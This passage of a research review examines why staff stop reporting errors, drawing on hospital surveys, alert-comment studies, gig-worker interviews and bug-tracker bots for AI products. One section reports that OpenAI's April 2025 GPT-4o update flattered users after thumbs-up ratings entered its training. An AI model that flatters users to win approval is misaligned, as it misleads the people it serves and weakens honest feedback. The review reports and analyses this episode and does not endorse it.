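The same model gives an adjusted odds ratio of 0.3 for people who feared a legal penalty (interval 0.13 to 0.82), so the estimates for futility and fear are about equal. But 94 per cent of the staff said the hospital had no reporting form, and an anaesthetist in one of the discussion groups didn't know how to disclose an incident or whom to tell. In a hospital like this, "lack of feedback" may partly mean that there was nobody to receive a report.

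An odds ratio from a single survey shows that two answers tend to come from the same people, but not which came first. People who seldom report may see less feedback because a hospital can only reply to reports it has received.

Suppose a hospital replies to 30 per cent of reports, chosen at random, and the replies don't change anyone's behaviour. Half of the staff send two reports a year and the other half send four. Of those who send two, 49 per cent get no reply (0.7 × 0.7), compared with 24 per cent of those who send four. A survey would find an odds ratio of about 0.33 for being a frequent reporter among staff who received no feedback, compared with those who received some. That is much like the ratio from Dessie, even though feedback had no effect here. Trials that add feedback to a reporting system avoid this problem because the researchers decide who gets replies.

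The bias could also go the other way. A conscientious nurse who reports often may have dozens of unanswered reports, while someone who never reports has none. A survey could therefore understate how much unanswered reports discourage people from reporting.

### Missing feedback, fear and long forms in Kuwait

In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, Alsaleh, Alsaeed and colleagues (2021) asked 208 doctors, nurses and pharmacists what kept them from reporting medication errors. A lack of feedback was the most common answer (31.3 per cent), just ahead of long and complicated forms (30.3 per cent). Far fewer cited fear of punishment (18.8 per cent).

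Over the previous year, 161 of the 208 staff had filed no incident reports and 47 had filed at least one. Since 65 people named missing feedback as a barrier, at least 18 of those 65 had filed nothing that year. They may have given up after earlier reports got no response, as the reporting rule (P × B > C) would predict. They may also have been repeating what colleagues told them, or have had nothing to report. Most of the staff said they had never been involved in a medication error, so the 161 people who filed nothing are poor evidence of a low reporting rate.

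The response rate of 96.7 per cent that Alsaleh and colleagues report counts only people who accepted a questionnaire. Of the 470 people the researchers approached, 255 refused, some because they had no time. Someone too busy for a questionnaire is probably also too busy for a long incident form, so the survey may understate how much workload discourages reporting.

### Futility against fear and workload

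Nurses elsewhere mention fear much more often. Smit and Peddle (2025), in *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, reviewed 16 studies published between 2019 and 2024 and found that fear was the dominant concern. Nurses worried about disciplinary action, lawsuits, their jobs and what colleagues would think of them. The table combines the two hospital surveys above with two surveys from the review.

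| Who answered | Missing feedback | Fear | Time or paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 291 staff in Ethiopia | 25% | 41% (blame), 33% (legal penalty) | Not among the listed barriers |
| 208 staff in Kuwait | 31% | 19% (punishment) | 30% |
| 139 oncology nurses in Saudi Arabia | No figure | 64% (legal action), 55% (disciplinary action) | 30% |
| 60 nurses in India | No figure | 78% (legal action) | 72% |

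Averaging these columns would be misleading because the researchers worded their questions differently. Comparing answers within one questionnaire is safer, but those results conflict. More people named fear than missing feedback in Ethiopia, but the order was reversed in Kuwait. Ethiopian law may explain part of the difference, since the penal code punishes staff who injure a patient through negligence.

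How often people name a barrier is also a poor measure of how much it reduces reporting, because people can face a barrier and still report. In Ethiopia, more people feared blame than complained of missing feedback, but fear of blame was not significantly related to reporting after adjustment for other factors.

In Smit and Peddle's review, nurses describe reporting as futile mainly when they talk about near misses, which are errors that someone catches before they harm a patient. In one of the interview studies, nine South Korean nurses had failed to report near misses. Some had sent detailed reports before, heard nothing back, and concluded that such reports were meaningless. This fits the reporting rule, since a near miss has hurt nobody and the benefit of reporting it (B) seems small. But these nurses also feared seeming incompetent, and some didn't think a near miss was an error.

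The insurance clerk's corrections are probably most comparable to near misses in hospitals. When she corrects a billing code before the insurer pays the claim, she has caught the error in time, so the only reason to write a comment is to prevent the next one. She is also reporting the model's mistake, not her own, whereas most of the fears in the hospital studies concern punishment for one's own mistakes or trouble with colleagues. Those fears should therefore matter less to her than to hospital staff, and the belief that reporting is futile should matter more.

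### Group discussions in South Africa

Futility, fear and workload can affect the same person at once. *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines* (Dlaba, Scheepers and colleagues, 2026) reports on 23 group discussions with 123 staff at three South African public hospitals. The researchers kept managers apart from their subordinates so that people could speak freely.

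One doctor said, "I filled in hundreds of PSIs, but nothing has happened", using the hospital's abbreviation for patient safety incidents. The doctor had lost motivation but was still filling in forms about the same incidents as three years earlier. This is some evidence that a sense of duty, or an order from a superior, can keep people reporting long after they stop expecting anything to happen. A physiotherapist in another group would have reported an incident that nobody saw, to be able to sleep at night.

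Other staff were less patient. A doctor described patients falling from broken beds that the hospital had no budget to replace, and said that problems like this "make you not bother reporting". An explanation might not have helped, because the doctor already knew why nothing changed. A junior doctor rarely heard what happened to reports, partly because the people at the meetings about them were mostly senior doctors. So there was some feedback, but it didn't reach whoever had filed the report.

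Nurses in the same hospitals feared disciplinary hearings and losing their jobs. One nurse and a colleague had received warnings from senior management because patients on their wards developed pressure ulcers. Yet managers also used fear to get reports. One nurse described a manager asking staff who hadn't reported whether they wanted to go to jail. Staff also complained that the form was long and that they had no time to fill it in.

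Dlaba and colleagues don't count how many people gave each reason, so their study can't rank the three, but it does show how they can combine. A nurse who reports a fall may spend half an hour on the form, risk a warning and still get no new bed. In that case, better feedback alone would raise P without lowering C.

Some staff in these hospitals didn't report incidents because they weren't allowed to. Enrolled nurses and nursing assistants may be the first to see an incident, but managers didn't let them complete the form. One manager explained that the form could end up in court and that a nursing assistant's report wouldn't be comprehensive enough. An employer that lets only senior staff comment on an AI system would lose reports in the same way, and a survey about people's motives for staying silent might not reveal it.

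### When managers ask for input they don't mean to use

A manager can invite suggestions without intending to consider them. Researchers who studied this at a Dutch healthcare organisation call it pseudo voice. They invited 325 employees to complete a survey, and 137 did.

The researchers measured pseudo voice indirectly, by asking employees to rate from 1 to 7 how much opportunity they had to influence decisions and how much their manager disregarded their input. The researchers then tested whether the combination of the two ratings predicted how often employees spoke up.

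Employees with more opportunity to speak up generally did so more (a coefficient of 0.30), but this coefficient was about 0.21 lower for each extra point of disregard by managers. The researchers conclude that pseudo voice makes people stop talking, but their figures support the narrower claim that an invitation to speak does less good when the manager ignores the answers. By the published coefficients, more opportunity would go with less speaking up only where employees rated disregard above 3, and their average rating was 2.08. The survey therefore gives little evidence on whether asking for comments and ignoring them is worse than never asking.

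Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict in their teams (coefficient −0.29). The researchers suggest that people who feel deceived by a manager take out their frustration on co-workers, who are safer targets. But people in a quarrelsome team may keep quiet to avoid another argument, and a single survey can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Fourteen of the 19 managers the researchers invited answered the same questions about disregard. Their average rating was 2.50, slightly but significantly higher than the employees' 2.08. The researchers infer that managers ignored input more often than employees realised. The difference could also arise because managers remember every suggestion they considered and turned down, while each employee knows only about their own. None of the questions measured whether managers had intended to use the input, so the survey can't show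 whether they asked for it insincerely or gave it real consideration before rejecting it.

Employees can't easily tell pseudo voice from genuine requests for input either. The researchers warn that people may suspect pseudo voice if a manager uses their input but never tells them. They add that a manager who hides pseudo voice well could benefit from seeming to listen, though probably not for long if the same people keep making suggestions. A software vendor that only seemed to listen would be found out even sooner, because the clerk sees the next day's codes.

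The study fits the explanation that people stay silent because speaking up seems futile, since disregard is close to the opposite of perceived influence. But the researchers didn't measure fear, and a manager who ignores suggestions may also punish people for making them.

### Nurses who may not override an algorithm

Some nurses in American hospitals say they can't act on their disagreement with an AI system at all. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, has surveyed nurses about this more than once. In one survey of 1,042 nurses, 24 per cent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which drew on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*.

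The survey's figures on overriding apply only to the 24 per cent of nurses, about 250 people, who had received a prompt they disagreed with. Among them, 17 per cent could override the algorithm, 31 per cent could not, and 34 per cent needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. So around 78 nurses had no power to override a prompt they disagreed with, which is 7 per cent of everyone in the survey and a much smaller share than readers might assume from the 31 per cent figure alone.

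The union also has an interest in the findings, because its president has called for an immediate pause on introducing AI in healthcare and its affiliates bargain with hospitals over the technology. Nurses who dislike AI may have been more likely to respond. In a separate 2024 survey of more than 2,300 of its members, National Nurses United found that 40 per cent of nurses in facilities with software that scores patients' risks or likely outcomes said they couldn't change the scores. Where devices used images and sound to assess things like pain and wounds, 29 per cent said they couldn't change the result. These figures also rely on nurses' accounts of what they are allowed to do, which may differ from a hospital's written policy.

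Becker's Hospital Review describes the case of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, who received an alert that her patient had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She was sure the algorithm had failed to take the patient's leukaemia into account. But she believed she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong, so she drew blood. The test was negative. The hospital, however, said that staff should treat such protocols as recommendations, and that it doesn't discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly violate standards of care.

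Beebe's account points to fear and a lack of permission. She did not mention expecting a hospital to ignore her. If she had misunderstood the rules, the hospital could have removed much of the fear by explaining them. Until then, its records would have shown a nurse following the alert, and someone counting overrides could easily have concluded that she agreed with it.

Some nurses in the survey couldn't override the algorithm, which is enough to explain why they didn't, without assuming that they were afraid to or thought it would be futile. A nurse who has to follow an alert might still tell the hospital that it was wrong, but the published figures don't show how many did.

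### Fear of reporting harmful AI output

HRreview's *Workers ‘staying silent’ over harmful AI errors for fear of retaliation* describes a recent survey in which 28 per cent of employees said they had seen AI tools at work produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased output. Three in ten said fear of retaliation made it feel unsafe to report such problems inside the company, while 90 per cent of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

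The figures come from WRITER (2026), a company that sells software for building and supervising AI agents. Businesses that worry about losing control of their AI are potential customers, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. WRITER surveyed 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees with the research firm Workplace Intelligence between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. The employees all had to be using generative AI at work, so the survey left out anyone who had already stopped.

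HRreview describes the survey as covering only the United Kingdom, but WRITER's press release also lists the United States, Ireland, the Benelux countries, France and Germany. The download page for WRITER's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) gives a different list, which includes Australia and omits Ireland and the Benelux countries. The same page shows that half of the 1,200 "employees" were managers, so only about 600 had no management role. WRITER doesn't explain how it recruited the respondents.

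The answer, as worded, describes defensive silence. But HRreview gives no figure for employees who thought a report would be ignored, so we can't conclude from the survey that fear matters more than futility. It also gives no reporting rate. The 28 per cent who had seen harmful output and the 30 per cent who felt unsafe may be largely different people, and some of those who were afraid may have reported an error anyway. A more useful survey would ask everyone who had seen harmful output whether they reported it and, if not, why.

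The executives' answers also differ less from the employees' than they seem to. If 30 per cent of employees feel unsafe, up to 70 per cent may feel safe, so an executive who says that employees are generally comfortable could be right about most of them but would still be overlooking a large minority.

There are still good reasons to take the fear seriously. In the same survey, 60 per cent of executives said they planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, and 77 per cent said they wouldn't consider promoting people who refuse to become proficient in it. According to HRreview, the survey report warns that people may stay silent to avoid seeming resistant to innovation. WRITER's examples of "sabotage", which 29 per cent of employees admitted to, include refusing to use AI. An employee who stops using a tool because it makes dangerous mistakes could be counted in that figure.

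### Couriers and drivers managed by an app

Software assigns food-delivery couriers their work, rates them and sets their pay, so they have little contact with managers. For *Tensions in algorithmic HRM*, Duggan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 couriers in Ireland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. One said, "At first, I used to complain all the time. Now I don't bother." Another, who lost pay for a late delivery after the app froze, complained through the chat and received an automatic reply.

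This sounds like acquiescent silence, and it is closer to learned helplessness than most workplace evidence, because the couriers had tried complaining and found that it achieved nothing. But they may also have given up on the chat because they sensibly judged that it didn't work. Many kept looking for other ways to improve their situation, such as sharing advice in group chats and avoiding restaurants that treated them badly, which helpless people would be unlikely to do.

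Duggan and colleagues prefer the term "enforced silence". They argue that theories of silence assume that a worker can choose whether to speak to a manager, but these platforms have removed the manager, so workers have nobody to tell. Customers' ratings make this worse. One courier waited about 20 minutes for a restaurant to prepare an order, and then the app lowered his rating because the customer complained that the food was cold.

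The term is useful for describing a channel that doesn't reach a human, but the older explanation still applies. The courier who used to complain all the time could still open the chat, and stopped because complaining was useless. Duggan and colleagues also suggest that platforms may have designed their systems to keep workers quiet. They interviewed only workers, so their study can show how the design affects couriers but gives little evidence of why the companies chose it.

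Some couriers stopped trying to correct the system and started giving it false information. One would wait until he was well on his way to a customer before telling the app that he had left the restaurant, which made his deliveries look faster. A platform that ignores complaints about unrealistic times may therefore stop receiving them, and the data it uses to set those times can become less accurate.

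These couriers seem to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that people would rather raise a problem with an algorithmic boss than a human one. But the boss in that study was imaginary, and the couriers had already seen what happened to their complaints.

A survey from China gives a more favourable picture of algorithmic management. In *Voice in the algorithmic era*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) questioned 260 delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers. Workers who felt that algorithms controlled their work more closely also said they spoke up more (a correlation of 0.46). Liang and colleagues attribute this to clear rules and constant tracking, which they believe make the platform seem fair and so encourage workers to make suggestions.

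Some of that link may come from overlap between the questions. The fairness questionnaire asked, among other things, whether workers had been able to express their views about the platform's procedures, which is close to asking whether they speak up. Because workers answered everything in one survey, speaking up and getting results may also have led some of them to see the platform as fair.

The more relevant result concerns a form of perceived influence that Liang and colleagues call voice endorsement, measured by items such as whether workers felt the platform would find their advice valuable. Among workers who scored high on it, fairness was strongly related to speaking up (a slope of 0.67). Among those who scored low, the slope was about half as large (0.32) and not statistically significant. Workers who think a platform doesn't value their advice may thus say little, even if the platform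 seems fair.

Liang and colleagues also interviewed 22 workers, whose accounts did not match the survey results well. Many called the algorithm unfair, and some said they had complained because of this. Several had since given up complaining. One driver called feedback "just a facade", and a rider said it was useless to tell the station manager about unreasonable orders.

The interviewees also worried about their livelihoods. Some were too old to find other work easily, and few had legal protection. Liang and colleagues treat this insecurity as a separate obstacle to speaking up, and it could well make workers afraid to annoy the platform. But when the workers explained their silence, they mostly said that speaking up was futile. One rider had told his station manager about a problem with a merchant. The merchant improved for a few days, and then the problem returned.

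## What happened to corrections in deployed software

Workers' accounts of being ignored depend on what they remember and choose to tell. Software often stores users' messages, so researchers can sometimes check what people wrote, whether they were right and whether anybody acted on it. One of the most thorough studies of this kind examined hospital software that used fixed rules rather than AI.

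### Comments that nobody read

Hospital record systems alert doctors when a patient's data meet certain conditions, such as low blood potassium in someone taking the heart drug digoxin. A doctor who disagrees can dismiss the alert and type a reason. At Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group now called Mass General Brigham, these comments were meant for audits, and nobody routinely searched them for complaints about the alerts. Then a student researcher reviewing dismissed alerts happened to notice that some of the comments were angry.

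Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, investigated the complaints and found real faults behind them.

| What the alert told doctors | What a doctor wrote | The fault |
|---|---|---|
| The patient takes digoxin and has low potassium, or no recent test | "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" (K is potassium) | The alert appeared when the laboratory had entered a word, such as "hemolyzed", instead of a number |
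| The patient has heart disease and should take a beta blocker | "He is on beta blocker!" | The rule didn't recognise carvedilol, which the drug list put in a separate class |
| The patient is due for a test of cyclosporine levels | "cyclosporine is eye drops!" | The rule didn't distinguish eye drops, which need no such test, from other forms of the drug |

After the hospitals repaired the first rule, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

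Aaron and colleagues then checked the rules systematically. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of them had at least ten comments. The researchers compared up to 50 comments on each of the 120 with the patients' records and the rule's logic. They called a rule broken if it had produced at least one alert contrary to its own logic, and found 62 broken rules. Another 13 worked as written but didn't account for important information in a patient's record, so the hospitals could improve them. Together these 75 rules made up 26.6 per cent of the 282.

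One mistaken alert was enough to count a rule as broken, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the alerts were wrong. But the researchers didn't check the 162 rules with few or no comments, so the true number of broken rules could be higher.

The unread comments would not have taken long to read. Doctors wrote 36,369 of them on the 120 rules in 660 days, or about 55 a day, and the average comment was 25 characters long. Doctors also used the comment box to explain their treatment decisions, and Aaron and colleagues didn't check whether the same doctors were still commenting at the end, so the total doesn't show that doctors go on reporting for years without an answer.

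### Which comments pointed to faults

A hospital with few staff needs to know which rules to check first. Aaron and colleagues tested three ways of ranking the 120 rules. The first used the share of a rule's alerts that received a comment. The second used the share of its comments that contained words or punctuation suggesting annoyance. For the third, a researcher labelled a sample of comments as worth investigating or not, and a simple statistical program (a naive Bayes classifier) learned which words distinguished the two.

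| Ranking method | Faulty rules among the top 20 | Chance that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 12.5 on average | 50% |
| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 | 49% |
| Share of comments with annoyed wording | 16 | 72% |
| Statistical program | 17 | 74% |

Counting comments was no better than picking rules at random. The content of the doctors' comments was far more informative, and a list of words expressing annoyance did almost as well as a program that took much more work to prepare. The researchers developed the list from comments in their own hospitals, so it may do less well where people complain in other words. It would also tend to miss polite reports, so the insurance clerk's calm sentence about physiotherapy codes would rank below a colleague's angry comment.

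### When staff began reading the comments

The hospital group started sending a daily email with all new comments to the team that maintains the alerts. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened there and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville between January 2019 and June 2022. Both organisations also put a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face on each alert. Clicking a face opened a feedback page, and the team received any written comment immediately.

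In one case, a developer preparing a screenshot changed an alert for anaesthetists to appear for every adult patient, and this version went live by mistake. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, well before the help desk passed on the problem. The team fixed the alert within four hours, but by then it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. In another case, a doctor wrote that a patient had "already received beta blocker". The drug was carvedilol again, and once the team added it to the list, alerts fell by 97 per cent.

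At Mass General Brigham, the team spends about an hour each working day reading the comments, plus up to half an hour on cases that need a closer look at the patient's record. Many comments don't help the team repair alerts. Some doctors typed their passwords into the box, apparently mistaking it for a login field. Others wrote "please discuss with patient" on an alert about MRI scans. These doctors believe they have told a colleague something important, but the scanning staff never see the comments.

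Rubins and colleagues try to tell everyone who comments through the faces what the team found and what it will do. They write that people are often grateful, but they don't report whether those people sent more feedback afterwards. At Mass General Brigham, however, people left only 2,033 comments through the faces and 393,444 in the ordinary box. The team replies to comments in the box only if it needs more information or wants to explain the alert, so most doctors whose comments helped to repair a rule may never have learned that anyone read them.

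The ordinary box received about 55 comments a day in the earlier period and about 315 a day in the later one. The increase could mean that reading the comments encouraged people to write more, but the number of different alerts had also roughly tripled. Aaron and colleagues don't report how many times alerts appeared in the earlier period, so there is no way to calculate whether doctors commented on a larger share of them.

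### Meaningless text in Riyadh

Doctors at two hospitals in Riyadh left an understandable comment on only about one in a thousand of the medication alerts they overrode. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million alerts from June 2015 to December 2017, of which doctors overrode 95 per cent. They had to choose a reason from a menu, which included "no overridden reason selected", and then saw a prompt to explain in their own words. They typed something in 13,461 cases, or 0.3 per cent of the overrides, and 68 per cent of those entries were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

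Haste could explain most of this. In the wards, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs doctors ordered. Nearly 80 per cent of alerts warned of a duplicate drug, and a doctor could trigger several by combining warfarin tablets of different strengths to reach the right dose. Two pharmacists who reviewed 307 overrides judged 79 per cent of them appropriate. Doctors facing this many irrelevant warnings have little time to explain why they overrode each one, and little to say about it.

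The form may have produced some of the nonsense, because people type a single letter when software requires text before they can continue. Doctors left the field empty more than 99 per cent of the time, so it can't have been compulsory in general, but some menu choices may have required an entry.

Doctors may also have thought commenting was pointless, since Alsaidan and colleagues don't describe anyone reading the comments and replying to them. If doctors had learned that commenting was useless, their early comments should make more sense than their later ones. The researchers couldn't check this because they had anonymized the doctors to protect them, so they couldn't follow one doctor over time. The researchers recommend promising doctors confidentiality, which would help if doctors were afraid to explain themselves but not if they expected nobody to read the explanation. Unlike some of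 the American nurses who needed permission to override an algorithm, these doctors could dismiss any alert themselves.

The low number of comments in Riyadh looks less like resignation when compared with the numbers elsewhere. At Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt, where staff read the comments, doctors and nurses left them on 1.8 and 0.9 per cent of alerts, respectively. In American primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) reports explanations in the doctors' own words for 18 of 496 overrides, or 3.6 per cent. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports 98 comments on 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in kidney disease, or nearly 8 per cent. These alerts differ too much to rank fairly, but they show that few people comment even when someone is reading. Haste is therefore a likelier explanation than futility for most of the empty comment boxes in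 Riyadh, though futility may have contributed.

A hospital that keeps doctors' identities in its records could tell these explanations apart. If doctors write nonsense because they are rushed, it should become more common as their alerts pile up during the day. If they write it because the form requires text, it should cluster on the screens with that requirement. If they have given up, nonsense comments should follow sensible ones by the same doctor that changed nothing.

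### Finding faulty alerts without comments

Hospitals can also learn from overrides without asking staff for written feedback. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, in the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The researchers asked a panel of more than thirty specialists why staff kept dismissing the worst alerts.

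Eight of the eleven alerts had steady override numbers, and for four of those eight the panel's main explanation was that regulations required the alert. The hospital may have had good reason to keep these four, but a nurse who dismisses one every day can't see that reason on her screen, so it probably looks to her as if nobody has noticed her overrides.

The override counts also didn't show why people overrode alerts. Overrides of one alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023. The panel wasn't familiar with the alert, and technical staff found no error in its logic. The researchers learned only through interviews that several changes had contributed to the rise, including the end of a rule that everyone wear masks.

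Counting overrides works best for alerts that bother many people. It could easily miss the cyclosporine fault in Boston, because repairing that rule made no significant difference to how often the alert appeared. Someone had to write "eye drops" for anyone to find the fault. An insurer that counts its clerks' corrections would probably find the physiotherapy code, since they change it so often, but it might never notice a rare mistake unless a clerk described it.

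### Testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's decision to release a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Experienced staff try out each new model before release in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that this one felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported flattery as a problem.

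Automated tests gave generally good results, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a comparison with the old one seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. The company released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against other evidence before overruling them, whereas the clerk's input is silently ignored. Some of that other evidence was also human input. The company had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, which made the model worse because users can reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes that adding the ratings helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check.

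The testers' warning also looks more important now than it did then. A manager can't tell from "slightly off" what to fix. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel the same about models that turn out fine, so we can't judge how much weight the warning deserved. If testers say it about every second model, a company that always listened would hold back half its models.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the measurements looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for flattery and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release. Within about a week of the release, the testers learned publicly that their concerns had merit. Under the reporting rule, that should raise their P. But a tester might equally remember that the company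 overruled her until users complained. In its account, OpenAI doesn't report whether its testers later spoke up more or less, or how they find out what happened to a concern they raised.

### Bots that close idle contributions

Open-source software projects receive bug reports and proposed changes from the public, often more than their volunteers can handle. In 2016 the DefinitelyTyped project declared "bankruptcy" and closed every unresolved proposal from before May of that year. Since 2017 many projects have used a program called Stale bot, which labels a report or proposal that has been idle for a set time, posts a warning and later closes it. By default, a similar tool from GitHub, the site that hosts these projects, applies the label after 60 idle days and closes the item after another 7.

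An entry can be idle because its author never answered a question or because no maintainer ever looked at it. In the second case, the bot rejects the entry and gives the project's own lack of response as the only reason.

Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development*, studied 20 large projects for a year before and a year after they adopted Stale bot. They looked at pull requests, which are finished code changes submitted for maintainers to review. For each measure, they projected the first year's trend into the second year and compared it with the actual results.

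| | Difference from the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Active contributors each month | 14% fewer |
| Pull requests accepted by the end of the year | 24% fewer |
| Wait for a first review, if the project later accepted the change | 21% shorter |
| Pull requests closed without acceptance, first month | 15% more |
| Pull requests closed without acceptance, by the end of the year | 10% fewer |

The number of contributors kept growing, but more slowly than before. Khatoonabadi and colleagues suggest that the bot may have frustrated people. The bot also intervened more often in pull requests from newcomers, who would be expected to give up soonest under the reporting rule.

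However, the study had no comparison group of similar projects without the bot. Fast growth often slows on its own, and a project may well adopt the bot when its maintainers are becoming overwhelmed, which could put contributors off regardless. The analysis also treats all 20 projects alike after adoption, although they used the bot very differently. At the Solana blockchain project it closed about 30 per cent of open pull requests in an average month, while the software collection nixpkgs didn't let it close any. If the bot drives people away, Solana should have lost far more contributors than nixpkgs relative to their earlier trends, and checking this would give better evidence than the average across all 20 projects.

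Writing a pull request also takes much more effort than reporting a bug, so contributors might stop sending code but still report errors.

### Automatic closing at AI companies

Anthropic uses several such programs on the public list of bug reports for Claude Code, its AI coding agent. The GitHub user azkore asked Claude to research and write an analysis of the list, and published it in March 2026 as *Claude Code Issue Tracker*. People had filed 32,769 reports in about 13 months and were adding roughly 2,000 each week. By the analysis's estimate, programs were responsible for between 49 and 71 per cent of closures. The range is wide because the estimate relies on the labels of closed reports, not on a record of who closed each one.

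When a user reports a bug that resembles an earlier report, an AI model posts a comment listing possible duplicates. Unless the user gives that comment a thumbs-down, a program closes the new report three days later. Another program locks it after seven more days, so nobody can add to it. If the bug is still there, the user has to write another report, which the model may match to the locked one. Anthropic's automatic message for other closures, such as those for inactivity, also asks people to open a new issue if the problem is "still relevant".

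Closing duplicate reports is sensible if somebody reads the original, but the counts don't show whether anyone did, so the analysis follows one problem in detail. Users could name their sessions in Claude Code, but the names disappeared from the menu after a few more exchanges. People filed at least 12 reports about this and related faults from January 2026 onwards. One user traced the cause to the menu reading only part of a long file, and others proposed repairs. By 14 March, nobody known to work at Anthropic had commented on any of the 12. An engineer did reply to a broader report about lost sessions, thanking people and promising to raise the matter with the team, but posted no public follow-up.

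Anthropic may have discussed the bug internally, and one user said that a new version fixed it before another broke it again about three hours later. People outside a company can't tell whether it used their reports without replying or ignored them. The bug was an ordinary programming error in a product built around an AI model, not an error by the model, but it is still relevant because people who notice the model's mistakes may well report them in the same place.

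These users posted more than 70 comments over two months, some with detailed analysis of the program's code. People who do that for free probably care a great deal about the bug or enjoy the work, so we can't infer much from them about the typical user, who may have lost one session name and never reported it. The total number of reports is also misleading, because a person who has to file the same bug three times adds three reports. Ignoring people could therefore increase the number of reports even as fewer people file them.

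Anthropic has changed at least one part of how it handles reports. According to its notes on the change, people used to see a new label on their report "with no explanation", and then, days later, a message that the report was closed. A program now posts a comment when it applies the label. This gives people a chance to respond before the report is closed, but it doesn't mean that a person has read it.

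Other projects explain more. In April 2026 a bot for the open-source AI agent OpenClaw closed about 4,000 reports in one day, according to BestHub's *AI‑Powered Bot ClawSweeper Closes 4,000 OpenClaw Issues in One Day*. The bot uses OpenAI's Codex to examine each report, posts a review and closes the report only on certain grounds, such as the fault no longer occurring in the current version. It can explain more closures than any volunteer could, but if its reviews are wrong, thousands of people will have real bugs confidently dismissed.

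The web framework Next.js, which is not an AI product, lets people object when a maintainer closes their report. A message offers to reopen it if they reply with a reason within 14 days. Next.js' *How we closed 1500 GitHub issues* (2026) says that 3 of the 1,459 closed reports had been reopened by early September, and takes this as a sign that most of the decisions were right. They may have been, but people who had given up on the project would not have asked either. The maintainers could test whether the decisions were right by picking fifty closed reports at random and checking whether the bugs still occur.

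### Complaints that proved right, and one that didn't

Users of Claude Code also complained for about two months in early 2026 that its work had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) summarises Anthropic's later explanation, in which the company confirmed that the complaints had a real basis and attributed them to three faults in the software around the models, not to the models themselves. One fault began on 26 March, when Anthropic made Claude Code delete the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software was meant to do this once, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful.

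The episode shows that many vague complaints can point to a real fault, as they did with GPT-4o. It doesn't show that Anthropic ignored them, because a company can spend weeks looking for the cause of a problem that users describe only as "worse".

Some alarming reports are mistaken. One user reported that Claude Code was destroying unsaved work by repeatedly resetting a folder. According to a commenter's update on Hacker News, the user later found that one of their own tools was responsible. Rushing to change Claude Code in response to the report would not have fixed the problem.

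Collections of AI incidents mostly record the harm rather than any warnings that were ignored. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, identified 286 workplace incidents in a public database built largely from news reports. They attributed 83 per cent of the incidents they could analyse to AI systems with traits that workers in those jobs wouldn't have wanted, such as being imaginative where the job called for practical answers. The workers gave their preferences in a separate survey, so the figure suggests that asking them might have helped, but it doesn't show how often an employer had ignored a warning or a request for a change.

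### Following the same person to the next report

The Boston records show that an organisation can leave accurate corrections unused for years. Nobody followed individual doctors from one comment to the next, so it's unclear whether being ignored made them stop writing corrections. The Stale bot research has the same limitation, because it counts contributors each month without tracing what each one did after a closure.

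Yet much of the necessary data already exists. GitHub publicly shows who filed a report, who or what closed it, and what the same account filed later. A researcher could compare people whose first report about an AI product got a reply from a person with those who heard only from a bot, much as Sjoberg and colleagues compared FixMyStreet users with and without a repair. This comparison would have the same weakness, since people who got a human reply might have been more committed from the start.

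Anthropic's rules offer a partial solution. According to azkore's analysis, Anthropic's programs don't close a report for inactivity once ten people have given it a thumbs-up. Reports with nine and reports with ten should be much alike, as should the people who wrote them, but the programs can close only those with nine. If people whose reports got nine later filed fewer reports than people whose reports got ten, closure would be the most likely cause. Few reports may fall so close to the threshold, and the records would still omit errors that users noticed but didn't report. But because a GitHub account works across projects, the records would show whether someone who stopped reporting to Anthropic had started reporting bugs in a competitor's tool.

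## Which replies to a report keep people reporting

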